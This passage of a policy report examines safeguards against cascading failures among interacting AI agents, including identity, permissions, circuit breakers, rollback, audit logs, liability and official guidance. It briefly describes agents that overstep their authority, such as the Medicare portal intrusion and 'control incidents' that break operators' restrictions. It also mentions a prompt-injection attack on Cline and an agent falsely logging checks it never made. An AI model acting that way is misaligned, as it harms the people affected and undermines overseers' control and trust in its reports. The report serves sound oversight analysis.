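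None of these incidents disabled a large part of the Internet. This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but agents have had wide access to live systems for only a short time. If they had a 20% chance each year of causing such an outage, the chance of two years without one would still be 64%.

Ordinary automation has already caused larger failures than any of these agents did. In October 2025, two months before the Kiro incident, a much larger AWS outage took many well-known apps and websites offline. Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The services failed together because they all depended on AWS, and an agent with enough access to AWS's systems could cause a failure just as large.

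## Proposed safeguards and the evidence for them

With narrower permissions alone, the Australian government still would not have known whose agent had entered the Medicare portal. Narrower permissions also do little to address a fault that thousands of agents share, or to stop people from approving work they haven't read. The table lists the main proposals for these problems.

| Proposal | Best evidence so far | Main cost |
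|---|---|---|
| Identity for agents | Arguments only | Privacy, and power for those who issue identities |
| Narrower authority | Reviews of real incidents | Agents stop and ask more often |
| Rate limits and circuit breakers | Models, and one experiment in which a limit ended a loop | Speed, and false alarms |
| Ways to undo actions | Long use in banking, and a prototype for agents | Uncertainty for sellers, and less careful users |
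| Different models | Simulations with mixed results | Some users get a weaker model |
| Stress tests of interacting agents | Small laboratory versions | Companies must share confidential data |
| Rules on dependence on suppliers | Rules already in force in finance, with no measured effect on AI failures | Overlapping national rules |
| Fewer, better-timed approvals | Experiments on people | Some actions go ahead unreviewed |
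| Records of what agents did | Experiments on displays, with little gain in accuracy | Privacy |
| Limits on human-like cues | Experiments on chatbots, with little effect on trust | Agents may be less pleasant to use |

### Identity for agents

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares agents to drivers. Training makes drivers safer, but roads also need traffic lights and speed cameras. Agents may likewise need outside systems that establish who is acting, control how agents deal with others and help repair damage.

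One such system is identity binding, in which a service confirms who the principal is, as a bank does with a new customer, and then links that identity to the agent or its actions. An agent ID is unique to one running copy of an agent, because copies of the same model can have different principals, tools and memories. The ID can also carry certificates, such as a statement of which tools the agent can use.

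Login tokens already help identify agents, but each works with only one service, so they can't show that the agent that booked a hotel room is the one that later emailed a client. Tang and Saadé want records of the whole delegation chain, including who authorised each agent, what permissions it had and how its settings changed. If an agent changed a date from 12 June to 12 May, an investigator could use these records to find that agent, and then everyone who received the wrong date.

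Identity binding would have helped against the false witnesses in Microsoft's experiment, because the target agents could have seen that one person controlled all three accounts. But an agent with a genuine identity can still make a mistake, and a stolen identity can help a failure spread, as Cline's stolen token did.

Chan and colleagues propose these systems but do not test them. Moltbook came closest to a trial. Owners confirmed their agents through X, but the site's exposed database let outsiders impersonate any agent.

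A trusted intermediary could keep an identity private and reveal it only when necessary, as Internet providers do in criminal investigations. But the intermediary would have a lot of power, since it could leak the records or refuse to register someone whose agent needs an ID to do business. Chan and colleagues also warn that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers.

Certificates are reliable only if the organisations that issue them are. The company TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies, often without making any checks. Research cited by Chan and colleagues found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it, perhaps because untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from being certified.

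### Limits on authority and speed

Tang and Saadé recommend giving an agent only the access its task requires, and withdrawing that access if its behaviour or circumstances change. For example, a traveller's agent might get a payment card that works for one booking of up to $300 and expires after an hour. A thief who stole the card number would gain little. The spending limit would not prevent the agent from booking the wrong date, though, because a room on that date might also cost $300 or less.

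The evidence for limiting agents' access comes mainly from incidents such as Cline's, where investigators could see which permissions let the failure continue. Nobody has rerun those incidents with narrower access to measure how many failures would remain and how much useful work the agents could still do.

Limits on how often an agent can act have had one small test, in Microsoft's experiment, where they eventually ended the message loop. A lower limit would have stopped it sooner but would also have interrupted agents with a lot of legitimate work.

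Chan and colleagues also propose agent channels, which separate agents' traffic from other traffic. If a harmful message began to spread, a hotel chain could close its agent channel while people continued to book through its website. This works only if most agents use the channel. Companies could attract them with faster service, but agents that can use ordinary websites have less reason to switch. Chan and colleagues therefore warned in 2025 that there might be little time to act. Mohanty (2026) already describes agents that can browse, click and type as proficiently as people in *Governing AI Agents*, a paper for the Centre for Responsible AI in Chennai.

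A circuit breaker stops activity automatically when a measurement crosses a threshold. US stock exchanges, for example, halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day. For agents, the trigger might be a sudden flood of nearly identical messages.

Automatic action matters because an outbreak can grow quickly. In the earlier example with *R* = 1.5, suppose each step takes a minute. After nine minutes, the message has affected about 113 agents on average. If a circuit breaker closes the channel then, the outbreak ends. If an operator takes another ten minutes to decide, the total reaches about 6,600.

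But a circuit breaker can also cause a failure by responding to a false alarm. When a storm cancels hundreds of flights, travellers' agents may all try to rebook at once, and a circuit breaker that treated this as an attack would leave the travellers stranded. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* describes a fictional disaster in which agents at cloud firms make this mistake. Some of the affected companies switch to their own servers, which overloads the electricity supply. Companies may therefore need to coordinate their circuit breakers so that shutting down one system does not overload another.

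In Kohli's simulation, a cap on agents' total trading softened the fall in prices, but this result doesn't show how agents built on language models would respond to a halt.

### Ways to undo actions

Rollback means cancelling or reversing what an agent did. Software can save a copy of a system before an agent changes it, and banks can void fraudulent payments. The operator of a messaging service could withdraw a harmful message before more agents read it. Chan and colleagues note that rollback is useful even if few organisations adopt it, unlike agent IDs, which are useful only if others recognise them.

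Reversing an action does not automatically reverse its consequences. If the traveller cancels the room in May, the client's agent still has the meeting in the wrong month. Someone would have to send a correction to everyone who received the wrong date, which is much easier with a record of the delegation chain. Other actions, such as disclosing a person's medical history, are practically impossible to undo.

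Easy reversal can also make people less careful, which economists call moral hazard. Suppose an agent gets one booking in 20 wrong, each mistake costs the traveller $200, and checking a booking takes $2 worth of time. An unchecked booking costs the traveller $10 on average, so checking is worthwhile. If the traveller can cancel any booking free of charge, the hotel bears the loss and the traveller has no financial reason to check. A $50 cancellation fee would raise the traveller's average cost to $2.50, making checking worthwhile again. Chan and colleagues suggest insurance with similar charges.

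### Reducing failures that many agents share

Using different models can limit the damage from a fault at one provider, but in Kohli's simulation it did not reduce selling caused by shared risk rules. Some people would also be using weaker models, which got their users worse prices in bargaining experiments.

Stress tests could reveal shared failures before they happen. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) report in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended AI-specific stress tests for finance by the end of 2026. They explain that the financial system's existing safeguards focus on human failures rather than failures that arise from interactions between agents.

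A useful test would have two rounds. In the first, testers would give isolated agents from many firms the same shock, such as a false news report, to identify correlated failures. In the second, they would repeat the shock with the agents connected, and the additional failures would show how much the connections mattered. Researchers have already given different models the same market scenarios, but only on a small scale. A larger test would require companies to share information about their agents, and a model update could soon make the results out of date.

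Financial regulators can also supervise suppliers that many firms depend on. The UK Treasury can designate a company as a "critical third party" if disruption to its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The company must then assess its resilience every year, run scenario tests and practise its response to incidents. In July 2026, Reed and colleagues expected the UK to designate major AI providers by the end of the year. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act contains similar rules.

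These rules can make a supplier less likely to fail, but they don't reduce the number of firms that would fail with it. They also cover only finance, and foreign governments may object to British supervision of their companies. Reed and colleagues doubt that regulators have enough expertise to spot systemic risks and suggest that AI providers might have to do the analysis. That would make regulators dependent on the companies they supervise.

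A less direct approach is to regulate the suppliers' customers. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority requires firms that outsource computing to obtain certain promises from their suppliers, including disclosure of developments that could seriously affect the service. Reed and colleagues say this encouraged suppliers to offer special terms to financial firms, but they expect AI providers to resist similar terms for agents because an agent's unwanted actions are so hard to predict.

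### Approvals, records and human-like cues

*Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), a post for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), discusses the problem of too many permission prompts. NIST warns that people who receive frequent requests may approve them by reflex, according to the Japanese technology site @IT (*ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*). One alternative the post describes is a "flight plan", a set of actions that a person approves in advance. Other software then stops the agent if it goes outside the plan.

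A traveller's plan might allow the agent to book one room between 10 and 14 June for up to $300. The software would block a booking in May, even if the traveller wasn't watching. But how well a plan works depends on the person who writes it. In the experiment by Salerno and colleagues, rules that people wrote in advance blocked less overreach than asking them to approve each action. Ready-made plans might work better, but NIST's case for them rests on argument rather than test results.

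The evidence for well-timed interruptions is stronger. In HAT-Lab, alerts that stopped the task helped people notice attacks. An approval step is probably most useful just before an action that is hard to reverse and affects someone else, such as sending an email.

People also need an honest account of what the agent did. Mohanty recommends records in which each entry has a mathematical link to the one before. If *r*ₙ is the latest entry and *h*ₙ₋₁ is the fingerprint of the earlier records, the new fingerprint is

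*h*ₙ = *H*(*r*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Here *H* is a function that turns any text into a short code, or fingerprint, and gives a completely different one if a single letter changes. If someone changes "May" to "June" in an old entry, its fingerprint and those that follow no longer match.

This method reveals later tampering if someone keeps a trusted copy of the latest fingerprint, but it doesn't check whether an entry was true when it was written. The model could write "I checked the dates" when it had not, so the entries should come from the software that runs the agent's tools. Even then, users can miss errors, as they did in the experiments on displays of agents' steps. The records may also contain private emails and purchases, so someone has to decide who can see them.

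Limits on human-like cues have the weakest evidence of the proposals against over-trust. The six-country experiment found that these cues had no average effect on trust, and no experiment tested them in an agent that could act. It would be reasonable to stop agents from claiming to have made checks they did not make, but that rule is about honesty and would apply equally to an agent with no name or personality.

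### What the EU AI Act means by systemic risk

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The European Commission can also designate other models as posing systemic risk, for example because many businesses use them.

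Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the systemic risks they find, monitor the models and report serious incidents. Separate rules cover "high-risk" uses of AI, such as deciding who gets a job or a loan. An organisation that uses a high-risk system will have to assign competent people to oversee it, keep logs, and suspend the system if it has reason to think the system poses a risk. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, the first of which now apply from December 2027.

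This leaves a gap when ordinary agents interact. Suppose travellers, hotels and accountants all use agents built on small models. None of the models counts as a systemic risk, and booking a room isn't a high-risk use. A wrong date can still pass through all these agents, and neither set of rules requires anyone to examine the whole network. If the agents used a powerful model, its developer would come under the systemic-risk rules, but the developer may not know how customers have connected their agents.

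Mohanty argues that regulators should assess agents by what they can do and how their failures might spread, as well as by sector. Reed and colleagues criticise the Act more broadly for relying on lists of required procedures, because a company can complete them all without becoming safer if lawmakers failed to anticipate the risk.

### Who is liable when an agent acts

An agent is not a legal person, so a victim has to claim against a person or an organisation. Tang and Saadé list several possible defendants: the developer, the platform that hosts the agent, the organisation that deploys it, the principal, and any attacker who manipulated it. Courts usually decide such claims by asking what each party could have foreseen, authorised and controlled. Those questions are difficult to answer when an agent chooses its own steps.

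Organisations can't escape responsibility by blaming the software. The Dutch tax authority argued that it had not discriminated against benefit applicants because no person had made the decisions, but the Dutch data protection regulator rejected this argument. The US Federal Trade Commission took action against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over its use of AI. Tang and Saadé read that case as a sign that large companies can't avoid responsibility by blaming a supplier. Neither case involved an agent of the kind discussed here.

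For contracts, a model law from the United Nations' trade law commission makes the user of an automated system responsible for its transactions, unless the other party knew, or ought to have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. The model law is binding only in countries that adopt it. Under its rule, the traveller would normally have to honour the booking for May. The traveller might not have to if the hotel had also received an email mentioning a conference in June, but it's unclear what a hotel "ought to have realised" when only its agent read the email.

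EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to apply a new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product. A victim can claim compensation for a defect without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers injury, property damage and some data loss, but not purely financial losses such as the cost of an unwanted hotel room.

Uncertainty about liability affects how people use agents. Tang and Saadé expect organisations to be cautious if they bear all the risk, and platforms to restrict their agents severely if the platforms bear it. More troublingly, Reed and colleagues find that companies have an incentive not to monitor their agents closely, because monitoring produces evidence of what a company knew and a company that barely monitors can plausibly claim ignorance. Rules that penalise companies for what they knew could therefore discourage the checks that would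 stop a cascade.

### Official guidance for agents

The US government has published guidance for agents but no binding rules on how they interact. NIST began an initiative on agent standards in February 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production*, 2026). On 27 October, it published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). They include a separate identity for every agent, minimal and temporary access, and a record that the agent can't alter (Biometric Update, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*). NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten, and plans demonstrations followed by a practical guide.

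NIST and two US security agencies also published ten voluntary practices for incidents on 16 October. The practices mainly address organisations that train or test agents. They include planning for agents to find weaknesses in their restrictions, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* adds that organisations should confirm they have contained an agent before it resumes work. (The documents use the term "super intelligence" instead of AI because of a September executive order.)

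The practices cover what the agencies call control incidents, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and breaks its operator's restrictions. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that actions caused by prompt injection don't count as uninstructed, because an attacker gave the instruction. The Medicare intrusion appears to fit this definition. The Cline attack does not, because it relied on prompt injection, and neither does the traveller's wrong date, because the agent made that mistake while doing its assigned task.

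In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) objects that the practices address AI laboratories and neglect the organisations their agents reach. Parnes has a commercial interest in the subject as co-founder of a security company, but OpenAI's long delay in notifying the agency responsible for Medicare supports the objection.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It is guidance for organisations, not a law. Mohanty uses the framework's description of the parts of an agent, but finds that countries and companies have yet to agree on liability, human oversight and limits on access.

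### New rules for networks, or existing law?

*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* argues for government action on whole networks of agents. Consultants and cloud firms mostly write about the danger a company faces from its own agents, because companies will pay for protection against it. No single company has the same reason to pay to prevent a network-wide failure. The article suggests that governments encourage or require AI companies to test how their models interact and publish the results. It also suggests a universal ID for agents.

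Nobody in this debate seems to think existing law covers everything, but some of its critics would keep much of it. Reed and colleagues conclude that the basic tools of regulation still work if regulators extend them to suppliers and monitor systems as they run. Mohanty expects existing rules to handle many of the risks and prefers voluntary commitments with independent checks for now, because the technology is changing quickly and companies disagree about safeguards. Most of Mohanty's interviewees work in the industry, although one researcher mocked voluntary commitments as "trust me bro". Microsoft, which sells agents, funded the work of Reed and colleagues and that of Tang and Saadé, but stricter rules for suppliers would also apply to Microsoft.

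Existing liability law could do a lot to prevent cascading errors if victims can trace them. Suppose an agent gets one booking in 200 wrong, each mistake costs the traveller $200 and other people $300, and checking a booking costs $2. The traveller's own expected loss is only $1 per booking, so checking isn't worth the cost. If the traveller had to compensate everyone else, the expected loss would rise to $2.50 and checking would be worthwhile. But a client who misses a meeting because of a wrong date can claim only if someone can show where the date came from, which may require the shared records and identities that supporters of new rules want.

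Liability is less effective against a large correlated failure. If a faulty update caused ten million wrong bookings at $200 each, the losses would total $2 billion. A small provider could not pay that, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it too little reason to prevent the failure. Requiring it to carry insurance would help, but Tang and Saadé report that insurers are still struggling to price the risks of agents.

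Introducing a universal ID early is also risky, because it would be hard to change once millions of agents depended on it, and a poor design could expose all the people and organisations they act for. Stress tests are easier to revise, and governments could start them without first deciding who should issue identities.
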